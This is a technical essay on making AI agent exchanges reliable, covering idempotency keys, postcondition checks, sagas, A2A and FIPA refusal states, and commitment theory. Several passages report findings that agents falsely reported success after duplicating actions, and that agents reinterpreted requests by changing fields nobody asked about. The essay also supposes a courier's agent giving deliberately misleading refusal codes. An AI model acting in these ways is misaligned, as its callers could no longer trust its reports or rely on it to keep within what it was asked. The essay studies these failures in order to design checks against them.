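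Repeating a request to set an address to X is harmless with a web service, but an agent may carry out the same request differently the second time. The agents Yagubyan tested varied more in the inputs they gave their tools (an average similarity of 0.69 out of 1) than in which tools they used and in what order (0.87). The first attempt may also have changed what the agent finds on the second. Suppose the courier's agent replaces the delivery address with X, and then the connection breaks. When the shop repeats "update the address to X", the agent sees that X is already the delivery address, concludes that the shop means the billing address, and changes that too.

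A similar problem arises when software restores an agent to an earlier point after a crash. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agent writes a slightly different request the second time, which the server accepts as new. It also found that none of the 12 agent frameworks it examined prevents this.

### Giving each request a key

The most effective remedy in Li's experiments was an idempotency key, a unique code that the caller attaches to a request and reuses if it sends the request again. The receiver acts on each key only once and answers any repeat with the original result, so a slow request and its repeat can't both take effect. When every service accepted keys, agents used them in 98% of runs without special instruction, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt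 or changed it for the second, for example by adding "-retry1". Ordinary code should therefore create and store the key, so the model can't alter it.

The key should identify one intended action. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes computing it from some of the request's inputs and returning the first result for any repeat of that key within 24 hours. This could fail if a customer changes an address to X, then to Y, then back to X on the same day. The third request would have the same key as the first, so the customer would see a success message while the address stayed at Y. A random key, saved with the request, avoids this.

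Idempotency keys work only if the receiver honours them. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), still a draft in October 2026, proposes a standard way to send them over the web. An agent also has to pass the key on to the database or payment service that makes the change. Otherwise it can still create a duplicate there, even if it recognises the caller's key.

### Checking the result

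A postcondition check is a test, run by the caller, of whether the requested result holds in the world. For the address update, it could be:

```
C = (delivery_address = X)
    ∧ (old_address is not in use)
    ∧ (billing_address is unchanged)
    ∧ (delivery_instructions are unchanged)
```

An update that left the old address in use would still meet the first condition. The last two catch damage to things the caller never asked the agent to change.

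*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a program that puts such checks between an agent and its tools. After an unclear reply, the program waits and then runs the check, which returns true, false or unknown. It repeats the request only if the result is false. At the highest fault rate, this cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on another. The experiment was small, with one inexpensive model, simulated tools and 25 runs per setting. In a separate comparison, agents that checked but never retried did about as well as agents that did both, so most of the benefit probably came from the checking.

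Their printed algorithm has a flaw that a caller should avoid. It returns "failure" after the last permitted retry without reading the reply, and also when the result is still unknown. A caller that believes this may start the whole job again. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) instead treats an unknown effect as a separate state and never counts a task with unknown facts as fulfilled.

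The shop should also look up the customer's record through the courier's ordinary web service if it can, rather than rely on the agent's word. This only works if the record is up to date. In Li's experiments, the strongest models duplicated 28% to 31% of the non-idempotent actions that they could look up, but only 13% of those that they couldn't. They trusted the record even when a slow request couldn't have appeared in it yet, whereas without a record they usually asked a human operator.

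A promise to check can have the same effect. Li gave GPT-6 Sol a safety program that said it would check before any repeat. For slow requests, the model then asked the operator in 3% of runs instead of 12%. Duplicates rose from 50% to 71% because the program couldn't detect requests in progress either.

### Reserving first, and preparing to undo

A caller that splits a request in two can catch many misunderstandings before they cause damage. It first asks the receiver to reserve the change. The receiver describes exactly what it will do and prepares to do it, but waits for the caller to confirm that the description is right. The first message may need interpretation, but "confirm reservation 118" leaves very little to interpret. Making reservations expire automatically also limits the damage if the caller crashes.

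*Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) describes an agent that manages network connections. The agent checks its policy, accepts a request, makes a plan, reserves the resources under a retry key, and then commits under a second key. When it commits, it records who authorised the action, its effect, the key, and any duty to compensate if something goes wrong. A caller needs much the same records to recover from a crash, because without them it can't tell whether it had already confirmed.

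Some jobs involve several receivers, and one may fail after another has finished. Database engineers handle this with a saga, a sequence of steps, each with a prepared undo step. If the third step fails, the program undoes the second and then the first. Suppose the shop needs the courier and then a warehouse to change an address, and each independently succeeds 85% of the time. In 12.8% of cases, the courier will have the new address and the warehouse the old one. If the courier's agent can undo its change 85% of the time, that share falls to 1.9%.

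An agent may also decline a request to undo a step, so the shop should ask about undoing before it starts. It should also get reservations from both receivers before confirming either, and leave the step that is hardest to reverse until last. Some effects can't be reversed. Wang and colleagues describe compensation as a new action that doesn't erase the old one. For example, the shop can't unsend an email that tells the customer about the wrong address, and can only correct it with a second email.

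### The address update from start to finish

These measures form one procedure, which begins with sorting the replies. The Agentic AI Foundation lists "rejected" and "authorisation required" among the task states in version 1.0 of A2A. The caller has to recognise other replies from their text or from the lack of it.

| Reply | Example | What the caller does |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a reason | "The parcel is on the van" | Changes the request or the receiver |
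| Refusal without a reason | "I can't do that" | Asks for the reason and retries once at most |
| Question | "What is the customer's phone number?" | Answers, or cancels at the deadline |
| Reported failure | "The database is unavailable" | Checks the record, then resends with the same key |
| Silence | No reply in time | Treats the effect as unknown and checks the record |
| Reported success | "Done" | Runs the postcondition check |

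Suppose a customer tells a shop at eight in the morning to send a parcel to X, and the courier's van leaves at noon.

1. The shop's program saves the goal, the old address, the billing address, the delivery instructions, a random key and a deadline of eleven o'clock. The deadline leaves an hour for another solution.
2. It asks the courier's agent to reserve the change: X should become the only delivery address, and everything else should stay as it is. The agent asks for a phone number, which the program finds in the customer's account.
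3. The agent offers to add X as a second address. This is a reinterpretation, but nothing has happened yet, so the program explains that X should replace the old address. The agent makes a new offer, which matches the goal.
4. The program confirms the reservation and attaches the key. No reply comes. The courier's record still shows the old address, but the confirmation may only be slow. The courier promises to process confirmations within two minutes, so the program waits that long, looks again, and resends the confirmation with the same key.
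5. The agent reports success. The check finds X in place and the old address gone, but the instruction to leave parcels with a neighbour has disappeared. The program asks the agent to restore that instruction. This is a new request, so it gets a new key. Repeating the original request would risk further changes.
6. The program then confirms the change that it had reserved at the warehouse. If the warehouse's agent now refuses and the shop can't persuade it, the program asks the courier to restore the old address, and checks that result as well.

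The courier's agent could also have refused the program's first request. If it had refused because it needed proof of residence, the program should have sent the proof. If the parcel had already been on the van, neither sending proof nor repeating the request would have helped. The program could then have asked for something else, such as leaving the parcel at a collection point, or tried another receiver, such as the courier's telephone desk.

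If nothing has worked by eleven, the program cancels any requests still open. The cancellation may arrive too late, so the program checks the courier's record once more before handing over to a member of staff. That person gets the saved history, including which requests may or may not have taken effect, and phones the courier. If the call fails too, the shop tells the customer before noon that the parcel will go to the old address.

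## What can agent protocols express about refusals, questions and changed tasks?

Ordinary code can act on a reply that has a standard label, such as "rejected". Without a label, a person or a language model has to read the text first. A protocol with labels for more of a receiver's possible responses therefore lets a programmer prepare for more of them.

FIPA's 2002 request protocol and A2A version 1.0, from 2026, both let a receiver refuse a request or report that it tried and failed. A2A also has labels for asking a question and for reporting missing authorisation. Neither has a label for reporting that the receiver did something other than what the caller asked.

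### FIPA's request protocol

In the request protocol of FIPA (2002), the receiver first decides whether to refuse or agree. A refusal ends the exchange. If the receiver agrees, it must later send a failure message, a notice that the action is done, or a notice that also contains the result. It can skip the "agree" message if, for example, it can finish before the caller's reply-by time. At any point, an agent can answer "not-understood", which may end the exchange and void any commitments made in it. The caller can also cancel, and the receiver then reports whether the cancellation worked.

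In FIPA's separate library of message types, an agreement can include a condition, such as "yes, but at low priority". A "propose" message offers to do something on stated terms. A refusal includes a reason, and the caller is entitled to believe that the action has not been done and that the receiver considers it infeasible. A failure means that the action was feasible and the receiver attempted it. A courier's agent would therefore refuse a new address if the parcel were already on the van, but report a failure if its database broke down while saving the change.

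FIPA's formal definition of a refusal requires the receiver to believe that the action isn't feasible, so it fits badly when the receiver is able but unwilling to act. Suppose the courier could still phone the driver but won't pay for the detour. Its agent can't honestly send a refusal unless the company's cost policy counts as one of the action's preconditions. The refusal may also give no real reason, since FIPA allows the constant "true" in its place, and the caller isn't guaranteed to understand a reason that is given.

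FIPA's messages never became a common way for companies' software to communicate, and several features of the standards probably contributed to this. A reason like "insufficient-funds" helps a program only if both sides' programmers have agreed on a vocabulary, or ontology, for the subject. In FIPA's own example of "not-understood", an agent fails to recognise the ontology that a question uses. Compliant agents only had to support one message type, "not-understood", so two of them might have had no other message in common. The request protocol explicitly excluded the effects of cancelling an action, unexpected endings and nested exchanges, which are the cases where a caller most needs rules. Buyers also couldn't test whether a product followed the formal definitions. For most jobs, a web service with fixed operations was enough.

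Agents that use language models don't need a shared ontology, because they can read a reason in plain English, but the program that called the agent may still need a label for that reason.

### The four objects in A2A

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reduces the A2A protocol to four objects. The protocol's maintainers froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, about eleven months after Google released the first version.

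- An Agent Card is a file, usually at a fixed web address, that states an agent's skills, its network address and its access requirements.
- A task is a unit of work, with an identifier that the receiver creates and a status that changes over time.
- A message is one turn in the conversation and can contain text, files or structured data.
- An artifact is something the task produces, such as a report or an updated customer record.

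The caller sees the receiver's card, the messages and artifacts, and the states that the task passes through. The design assumes that the caller can't see the receiver's tools, memory, model or plan.

A receiver doesn't have to create a task. A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* describes agents that answer only with messages, agents that always create a task, and hybrids that discuss a job in messages before creating a task. Only tasks have states, so if a courier's agent declines with a plain message such as "Sorry, we can't change that address", the caller's code for rejected tasks won't run. Ghumare warns developers that a client must be ready to treat a message as the complete answer. A careful caller therefore reads every plain message before assuming that work has started.

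### What each task state means

A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines eight meaningful states and a ninth, UNSPECIFIED, for a task whose state is unknown.

| State | Meaning | What the caller can do |
|---|---|---|
| SUBMITTED | The receiver has acknowledged the task | Wait or cancel |
| WORKING | The receiver is processing the task | Wait or cancel |
| INPUT_REQUIRED | The receiver needs more information | Reply with the same task identifier, or cancel |
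| AUTH_REQUIRED | The receiver needs a credential or an approval | Arrange it, dispute it or cancel |
| COMPLETED | The task finished successfully | Start a new task |
| FAILED | The task finished with an error | Start a new task |
| CANCELED | The task ended early because of a cancellation | Start a new task |
| REJECTED | The receiver decided not to perform the task | Start a new task |

The last four states are final. A caller gets an error if it sends another message to a task in one of these states or tries to cancel it. A shop that finds new evidence after a rejection can't reopen the task, but it can start a new one in the same conversation and refer back to the old one.

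REJECTED means that the agent "has decided to not perform the task". The agent may decide this when it creates the task, or later, once it determines that it "can't or won't proceed". This covers the unwilling courier, which FIPA's definition fits badly. But because one label covers both "can't" and "won't", the caller cannot tell from it whether to offer more money or look for another courier.

A task is REJECTED when the agent decides not to do it, and FAILED when an error prevents the agent from completing it. If the courier's agent finds that the parcel is on the van and decides not to change the address, the task is REJECTED. If the agent tries to save the new address and the database returns an error, the task is FAILED. Resending the request may help after a failure but probably won't after a rejection.

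An agent may already have changed something when it rejects a task. Under FIPA, a caller that receives a refusal is entitled to believe that the action has not been done. A2A's definition of a rejection includes no such assurance, and A2A lets an agent reject a task halfway through. The courier's agent might delete the old address, discover that X is outside its delivery area, and then reject the task. A caller should check the record after a late rejection, as it would after a failure.

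INPUT_REQUIRED and AUTH_REQUIRED both interrupt a task without ending it. INPUT_REQUIRED means the receiver needs information, such as a phone number, and the caller continues the task by sending that information. AUTH_REQUIRED means the receiver needs permission, such as access to another system or a person's approval before a destructive step. The receiver normally gets the credential by a separate route so that other agents in the chain can't read it. The receiver may then resume work without any message from the caller, so the caller has to monitor the task to know that work has resumed.

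A caller that is working for someone else can pass an authorisation request on to them by moving its own task to the AUTH_REQUIRED state. Ghumare notes that, under the specification, the state doesn't authorise anything by itself, and a credential obtained during one interruption doesn't automatically cover later messages.

### Different products, different labels

A caller can rely on these distinctions only if receivers implement them the same way. In Corti's *Task lifecycle*, part of the documentation for a commercial agent platform, a submitted task can move to WORKING, REJECTED or AUTH_REQUIRED, and a working task can move to COMPLETED, FAILED or INPUT_REQUIRED, among others. Corti says rejection happens before processing, because the customer has run out of credits or the agent's configuration is invalid. A2A's definition is much broader, since it also covers an agent deciding not to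 continue after work has begun.

Corti's labels also depend on how the caller connects. A2A offers three formats for the same operations, and the specification requires an agent to return equivalent results in every format it supports. But over REST, Corti reports both REJECTED and AUTH_REQUIRED as FAILED, with an explanation in text. A program that relies on the label might then resend a request that the platform had rejected, or give up on one that only needed a login.

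Google's documentation has a smaller discrepancy. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* and another page of Google Cloud's reference documentation both repeat the specification's definition of REJECTED. But the other page describes AUTH_REQUIRED as neither an interrupted nor a final state, whereas in version 1.0 it is an interrupted state. This classification determines when a waiting caller gets its answer.

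### The default call waits

By default, the operation that sends a message doesn't return until the task reaches a final or interrupted state. If the courier's agent needs twenty minutes, the shop's program waits twenty minutes. Ghumare considers this default sensible for an answer that takes five seconds, but also the most likely reason developers' agent calls time out.

The caller can avoid the wait by setting an option called returnImmediately. The receiver then returns the task as soon as it has created it, and the caller can ask for the status at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or give the receiver a web address to notify. The specification's summary of the operation requires an immediate return in every case, but the detailed rules make waiting the default, so a developer should test what a particular receiver does.

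The receiver creates the task identifier and sends it to the caller in the response. If the connection breaks while the caller is waiting for that response, the task may be running under an identifier the caller has never seen. Version 1.0 of the protocol added an operation that lists a caller's tasks, most recently updated first, so the caller can search for the missing one.

Resending the message is riskier. Each message has an identifier that the receiver may use to detect duplicates, but it doesn't have to. A caller that wants the protection of an idempotency key therefore needs to know whether the receiver checks for duplicates. The protocol, including the Agent Card's standard fields, provides no standard way to find out.

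### The address update in A2A

Suppose a shop asks a courier's agent at eight in the morning to replace a customer's delivery address with X. It sets returnImmediately and watches the task. A successful exchange might look like this:

```
08:00  SUBMITTED       the courier's agent creates the task
08:00  WORKING
08:01  INPUT_REQUIRED  "What is the customer's phone number?"
08:02  WORKING         the shop has replied with the same task identifier
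08:03  AUTH_REQUIRED   "The customer must confirm the address on our website"
08:40  WORKING         the customer has confirmed
08:41  COMPLETED       artifact: the new delivery record
```

The shop's code can respond to each label without interpreting the text, although it needs help to interpret the question that comes with INPUT_REQUIRED. When the label is AUTH_REQUIRED, the code passes the explanation to the customer and keeps monitoring the task, because the customer deals with the courier directly.

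The same task could end in other ways. If the customer doesn't confirm until 12:10, the van has left and the agent moves the task to REJECTED. If the database breaks down at 08:40, the task becomes FAILED. If the customer never confirms, the task can stay in AUTH_REQUIRED indefinitely. FIPA messages have a reply-by time, but the standard fields of an A2A request don't include a deadline, so the shop has to keep its own and cancel the task at 11:00. The specification doesn't guarantee that cancellation will succeed.

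The protocol is less suited to cases where the courier's agent wants to add X as a second address instead of replacing the old one, because it has no state for a counter-offer. A careful agent could describe its plan in a plain message before creating the task, or stop at INPUT_REQUIRED and ask whether the plan is acceptable. A less careful agent would add X and report COMPLETED, producing the same sequence of states as a success.

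### What the states leave out

A task's status contains a state, an optional message and an optional time. These and the other standard fields omit four things that would help a caller predict or interpret what a receiver does.

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol has no code for why an agent refused a task. Its specification defines nine errors of its own, but these concern the exchange itself, such as an unknown task identifier or an unsupported protocol version. When an agent rejects a task, any explanation goes in the message, usually as ordinary text. By contrast, SCIM, a standard for managing user accounts across services, has keywords that explain an error in a form software can read.

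Agent protocols also have no way to express a binding acceptance. In A2A, SUBMITTED means only that the receiver has acknowledged the task, and WORKING means only that it has started. Neither state guarantees a result, since an agent can reject a task at any time before it ends. FIPA's "agree" is slightly stronger because the agent that sends it states an intention to act. The owner of an A2A agent can sign its Agent Card so that callers can detect a forgery, but a task has no field for a signature. A shop that wants to prove that the courier accepted its request has only its own log and the task history, and the courier's agent chooses what to keep in that history.

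An Agent Card also doesn't include the agent's success rate. For each skill, it lists a name, a description, tags and sometimes example requests. The specification describes skills as things the agent "is likely to succeed at", but doesn't quantify that likelihood. A success rate would help a caller choose between two courier agents, although each agent would be reporting its own.

The most serious omission is a standard way for an agent to report that it has interpreted or changed the request. The caller sees only its request and the resulting artifact, with no field for how the agent understood the request. *Life of a Task* advises an agent to ask for clarification when it can't tell which earlier result a request refers to. That doesn't help when an agent confidently chooses the wrong meaning, because it won't notice the ambiguity.

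An agent should put a note about how it interpreted a request, such as "treating this as an extra address", in the final status or the artifact, where the caller can retrieve it later. The A2A Protocol specification warns that messages are not a reliable way to deliver critical information. A caller that loses its connection may miss progress messages, and the receiving agent doesn't have to keep them.

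### Filling the gaps with extensions

Developers can add the missing fields through extensions, which A2A supports for this purpose. An agent lists its extensions in its Agent Card, and the caller names the ones it wants to use. An extension for refusals could attach a small block of data to the message, as in this invented example:

```
"metadata": {
  "https://example.com/refusal/v1": {
    "reason": "parcel_on_van",
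    "changes_made": "none",
    "could_change_if": "customer accepts a collection point"
  }
}
```

The shop's program could act on each line without a language model. The lines would give the reason for the refusal, state that the program has nothing to undo, and specify what to ask for next. A similar block on a completed task could restate the request as the agent interpreted it, which the program could compare with the goal it saved at the start.

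An extension works only if both sides support it. If a caller asks for a version that the receiver doesn't have, the receiver should normally carry on without the extension. The shop's program must therefore be able to handle a refusal that arrives with no code. Competing extensions would also bring back FIPA's ontology problem, because a program written to handle "out_for_delivery" can't interpret "parcel_on_van".

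The standards body Ecma International instead standardises an envelope for messages whose content can be ordinary language, in its Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP). A receiver can therefore give any reason, ask any question or propose any change, including ones the protocol's designers did not foresee. However, the caller needs a language model to interpret the content, and that model may misinterpret a refusal just as the receiver may misinterpret a request. A2A messages can already contain the same text, and A2A adds the labels.

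### What Eon found in production

The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, published in August 2026, describes how Eon, a cloud data company, used the A2A protocol. Eon had built an assistant that answers employees' questions by passing them to specialist agents. About twenty of these agents ran inside one service and needed no protocol. Eon chose A2A when some had to run elsewhere, including agents that customers might build and whose code Eon would never see.

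Eon's engineers choose between A2A and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, by asking who decides what an answer means. An MCP server returns rows of data, and the caller interprets them. Eon's data agent takes a question and decides which tables to combine and how to define the quantity requested. If a manager asks for the number of active customers, the agent decides which customers count as active.

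That choice can depend on who is asking, because Eon's customers may define "active customer" differently for different teams and regions. A2A authenticates the program that makes the call, but it has no standard field for the person the program is acting for. Without that information, the receiver answers as if the request came from the program. Eon's engineers worked around this by putting the user's identity into the identifier that groups messages into a conversation. This works because Eon controls both ends; the specification discourages callers from inventing that identifier unless they know how the receiver will process it.

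A courier would have the same problem with an address change. It may be sure that the request comes from the shop but not know who started it: the customer, a shop employee or someone who had stolen the customer's password. If the courier treats those cases differently, it will seem unpredictable to a shop that has no standard way to tell it which case applies.

The engineers considered the biggest gap to be provenance, the record of where an answer came from. A statement that tasks "succeeded 41,203 times last week" doesn't show which tables or definitions produced the number, so a second person can't check it. Eon wrote an extension to carry that context. Provenance would also expose many reinterpretations, since a manager who sees the definition of "active" can tell whether it is the intended one.

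The engineers would choose A2A again. They valued the Agent Card most, because it let their assistant read a new agent's skills and start sending it questions without changes to the assistant's code. Their account covers one company's experience with version 0.3 and includes no figures on how often agents refused or misread a question. But both of the gaps they describe remain in the standard fields of version 1.0.

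### How widely companies use A2A

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported in April that more than 150 organisations supported the protocol and that companies in several industries were using it in production. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) lists supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms among its uses, and says that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built in support for it. Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) announced that developers using Microsoft's Agent Framework for .NET could call A2A agents and offer their own.

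These announcements come from organisations that promote A2A or sell products that use it. They show that the protocol is easy to obtain, but not how many requests agents send each other or what share of those requests cross from one company to another. An optional standard can also be widely supported but little used. Version 1.0 has spread gradually. The JavaScript toolkit reached a stable release four months after the freeze, according to Ghumare, and Eon was still on version 0.3 in August.

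The most useful missing figure for a caller is how often receivers use each state. Researchers have measured status codes from web services for years, but the adoption reports have no comparable data for REJECTED or INPUT_REQUIRED. A programmer can write a branch for each state but can't tell from these reports which ones a typical receiver sends.

### Does a richer vocabulary help if receivers misuse it?

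More labels may be useful only if receivers apply them truthfully. FIPA assumed truthfulness in its definitions, in which an agent that informs another of something believes it to be true. In a footnote, FIPA acknowledged that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but it left those cases outside the standard. A2A doesn't define its states by what the agent believes. Developers can use A2A's test tools to check that a card is well formed and that updates arrive in a permitted order, which is more than FIPA offered, but such tests can't show that a task marked COMPLETED is actually complete.

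A label doesn't have to be perfectly accurate to be useful, however. In the earlier courier example, the agent accepts 10% of requests if the parcel is on the van and 95% if it is in the depot. An unexplained refusal makes it 82% likely that the parcel is on the van, so a second attempt has a 25% chance of success. Now suppose each refusal comes with a code, "on van" or "other", which is right nine times out of ten:

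```
P(van | refusal, code "on van") = 0.82 × 0.9 / (0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1) ≈ 0.98
P(van | refusal, code "other")  = 0.82 × 0.1 / (0.82 × 0.1 + 0.18 × 0.9) ≈ 0.33

P(second attempt succeeds | "on van") = 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.95 ≈ 0.12
P(second attempt succeeds | "other")  = 0.33 × 0.10 + 0.67 × 0.95 ≈ 0.67
```

The caller now knows to retry after "other" and to look for an alternative after "on van", even though one code in ten is wrong. The code is useful to the extent that it varies with the real cause. If the agent gave the same code for every refusal, the chance would stay at 25%.

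A deliberately misleading code can be worse than no code. If the courier's agent answers "on van" whenever a change would cost money, a shop that trusts the code will stop asking for the change even though the parcel is still in the depot. The shop could discover this by comparing the codes with later tracking data, but only after several customers have missed their parcels.

Sometimes a receiver has good reason to say little. A bank's agent that suspects fraud shouldn't explain its suspicion to a caller who may be the thief. Similarly, under the A2A specification, a server should not reveal in its errors whether a task doesn't exist or the caller lacks permission to see it. A vocabulary of reasons should therefore include "reason withheld", so that a receiver can keep its reason private without giving a false one.

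The larger limitation is that many failures never produce the right label. In the earlier coding experiments, pairs of agents mostly failed without refusing, and in Li's experiments, agents that had duplicated an action usually reported success. Such an agent may believe the job is done, in which case it would mark the task COMPLETED in any protocol. REJECTED and INPUT_REQUIRED help only when the receiver recognizes that it won't do what the caller asked. Otherwise, the caller still has to check the result itself.

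## How can commitments and penalties bind a receiving agent?

Under A2A, a receiver can reject a task even after starting it. But an agent that can refuse tasks can still be dependable if its right to refuse ends at a known point.

### The Contract Net

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, put that moment at the bid. The protocol was for networks of processors that share the work on a large problem. The processor with a task to hand out is the manager for that task, and the processor that carries it out is the contractor. In Smith's simulated example, managers look for sensors to track vehicles over a wide area.

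1. A manager announces a task. The announcement describes the work, says who is eligible (here, processors with sensors in area A), lists what a bid must contain and sets a deadline for bids.
2. Each eligible processor ranks the announcement against the others it has received. When it is idle, it may bid on the one it prefers, giving its position and its sensors.
3. The manager compares the bids and awards the contract to one or more bidders.
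4. The contractor does the work and reports the results. It can also split the task and become the manager of the parts.

A processor can decline a task by not bidding. A missing bid gives the manager little information, so Smith added three optional replies: BUSY, INELIGIBLE and LOW RANKING. A manager that receives only BUSY replies can wait and announce the task again, while one that receives only INELIGIBLE replies can relax its requirements. A2A's single REJECTED label covers all three cases.

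Bids are binding, and a processor can have several open at once, so it may win several contracts and have to work through them in order. Smith accepted the resulting delays because letting winners refuse would add at least one message per contract. A manager that already knows which processor it wants can skip the bidding and send it the contract. That processor never made a bid, so it may refuse, and its refusal includes a reason.

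Smith's network had no penalty for a contractor that broke a commitment. The processors shared a goal, and their programs queued whatever tasks they had won. But a shop and a courier have separate finances, so they need a record of what each owes the other and a reason to meet those obligations.

### What a commitment contains

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, supplied the record with a theory of social commitments. A social commitment is an obligation of one agent, the debtor, to another, the creditor. It has a condition and a promised result:

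```
C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

C(courier, shop, shop pays $5 by 11:00, X is the only delivery address by 12:00)
```

The courier owes nothing until it creates this commitment, so it can decline a request without breaking a promise. Once the commitment exists, the courier owes the result if the shop pays in time, and violates the commitment if the old address is still in use at noon after the shop has paid. The result needs a deadline, because without one the courier could always say that it was about to make the change.

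The creditor doesn't have to be the one who benefits. In Singh's essay *Commitments in multiagent systems*, a shipper commits to a merchant to deliver a package to a customer. The essay also gives each commitment a context, the organisation whose rules apply to it. For a sale on eBay, the context is eBay, which might penalise a seller who doesn't ship the goods.

Agents can change commitments after creating them. *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution* (Yolum and Singh, 2002) defines six operations on commitments and specifies who may perform each.

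| Operation | Who may perform it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The courier offers to change the address for $5 |
| Fulfil | Debtor | The courier makes the change |
| Cancel | Debtor | The courier withdraws, usually with a new commitment to compensate the shop |
| Release | Creditor | The shop says that it no longer needs the change |
| Delegate | Debtor | The courier passes the duty to a local carrier |
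| Assign | Creditor | The shop transfers its claim to the customer |

In the life cycle shown in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, a debtor that cancels a commitment violates it only if the creditor has already met the condition. Before then, cancelling just ends the commitment.

Delegation is riskier for the caller than it appears in the table. Under these formal rules, the debtor can pass its commitment to another agent without the creditor's consent, so a shop that trusts its courier may end up relying on a local carrier it knows nothing about. Contract law normally requires the creditor to consent before a debtor is replaced. Promise theory is stricter, since it lets an agent promise only its own behaviour. A shop should therefore insist that the courier remain responsible for whatever it passes on.

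### Language models and the right to release

Language models often misjudge who may cancel a promise. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models as assistants in a company's chat channels. In one scenario, Alice asks the assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and it promises to. Someone then cancels the request, and later the assistant gets a message that the agenda is final. Only Alice, someone she has named, or someone the operator's policy authorises may release the assistant from its promise.

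Smaller models tended to lose track of valid releases. Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promised action in 69% of runs after the creditor had directly cancelled the promise, even though it had often acknowledged the cancellation a few turns earlier. Larger models tended to accept invalid releases. Without a stated policy, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs after a colleague of equal rank told it to, and in every run after the creditor's manager did. Some of those drops had another cause, since it also dropped 17% of the promises that nobody had cancelled.

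A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a promise raised Sol's share of fully correct responses from 50% to 81%. GPT-6 Luna reached only 49% with the policy, but 83% when it also kept a ledger of its promises, which showed whether each one was still open. A courier could keep such a ledger in ordinary code and have the code reject a release from anyone except the shop. Otherwise, a warehouse's offhand message that "they don't need the new address any more" might undo the shop's agreement.

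### Why a caller can check a commitment but not an intention

FIPA defined its messages by what the sender believes and intends, which nobody outside the sender can inspect. A commitment instead depends on what the agents have said and what has happened since. To check whether the courier has kept its commitment, the shop needs only the offer, proof of payment and the delivery record.

Singh shows how far an agent's commitments can diverge from its goals with the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline has a commitment to every passenger, but it can't have the goal of boarding all 120. It expects some not to turn up, and if too many do, it compensates those it can't board. The passengers' claims are valid regardless of the airline's plans.

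A commitment is checkable only if the creditor can observe the events that decide it. The broken promise in the earlier coding experiments was specific, but the partner couldn't check it before the merge. Singh similarly notes that if a merchant promised a customer the oldest cello string in stock, the customer couldn't tell whether that was the string that arrived. A shop should therefore ask a courier to commit to outcomes that the delivery record will show, and let the courier decide how to achieve them.

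Both sides also have to agree on which messages create commitments. A stockbroker's price quote only reports the last known price, whereas a shop's quote is usually an offer to sell. Singh notes that such an offer may last 30 days between businesses but only a minute for an airline ticket. "We can change that for $5" is just as ambiguous, so the shop and the courier should agree in advance whether it binds the courier and for how long.

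Recording an agent's commitments lets both sides recognise a violation, though it can't prevent one. Engineers new to the idea often ask how to guarantee compliance. Singh considers the question misguided, because an agent doesn't behave any better when nobody writes its commitments down.

### Protocols without a fixed order of messages

Most protocols list the permitted sequences of messages, which rules out some harmless shortcuts. Yolum and Singh gave the example of NetBill, a system for selling digital goods. In its standard sequence, the customer requests a quote, receives it and accepts. The merchant then sends the encrypted goods, the customer pays, and the merchant sends a receipt with the decryption key. Sending a quote unasked, or goods as a free trial, would break the sequence even though neither side would object.

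Yolum and Singh instead specified how each message changes the commitments between the two agents. The messages can come in any order as long as no unconditional commitment remains open at the end, which would mean that an agent hasn't done what it committed to do. Agents that can reason logically can plan their own sequence of messages to reach an acceptable ending. For agents that can't, a programmer can compile the rules into a fixed set of states.

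Some order is still necessary, since a courier can't quote for an address it doesn't know. In a 2025 lecture, Singh's *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, the argument is that one autonomous party can't direct another's steps, because neither controls the other, but information can still flow between them. Singh (2011), in *Information-Driven Interaction-Oriented Programming*, built a small language on this idea, called BSPL (the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language). One of its examples, a protocol for placing an order, needs few changes to cover an address update:

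```
AddressChange {
  roles Shop, Courier
  parameters out ID key, out address, out fee, out decision

  Shop -> Courier: ask    [out ID, out address]
  Courier -> Shop: offer  [in ID, in address, out fee]
  Shop -> Courier: accept [in ID, in address, in fee, out decision]
  Shop -> Courier: reject [in ID, in address, in fee, out decision]
}
```

"In" marks information that the sender must already have, and "out" marks information that the sender supplies for the first time. The courier can't send an offer before it receives the address, and the shop can't accept before it learns the fee. Accept and reject both supply the decision, and each item of information can have only one value for a given ID, so the shop can send either message but not both. A repeated copy of the same acceptance changes nothing because it adds no information. This gives the messages some of the protection of an idempotency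 key.

The commitments form a separate layer. Here, the offer would commit the courier to changing the address if the shop accepts and pays. If the courier never makes an offer, the exchange stays incomplete, but nobody has violated anything.

Two agents can disagree about their commitments when their messages cross. Suppose the courier withdraws its offer just as the shop pays. The shop may conclude that the courier owes it the change, and the courier that it owes nothing. *Tosca* (2017) describes a way to generate protocols that lead both agents to compatible conclusions about their commitments, even though neither sees everything the other does.

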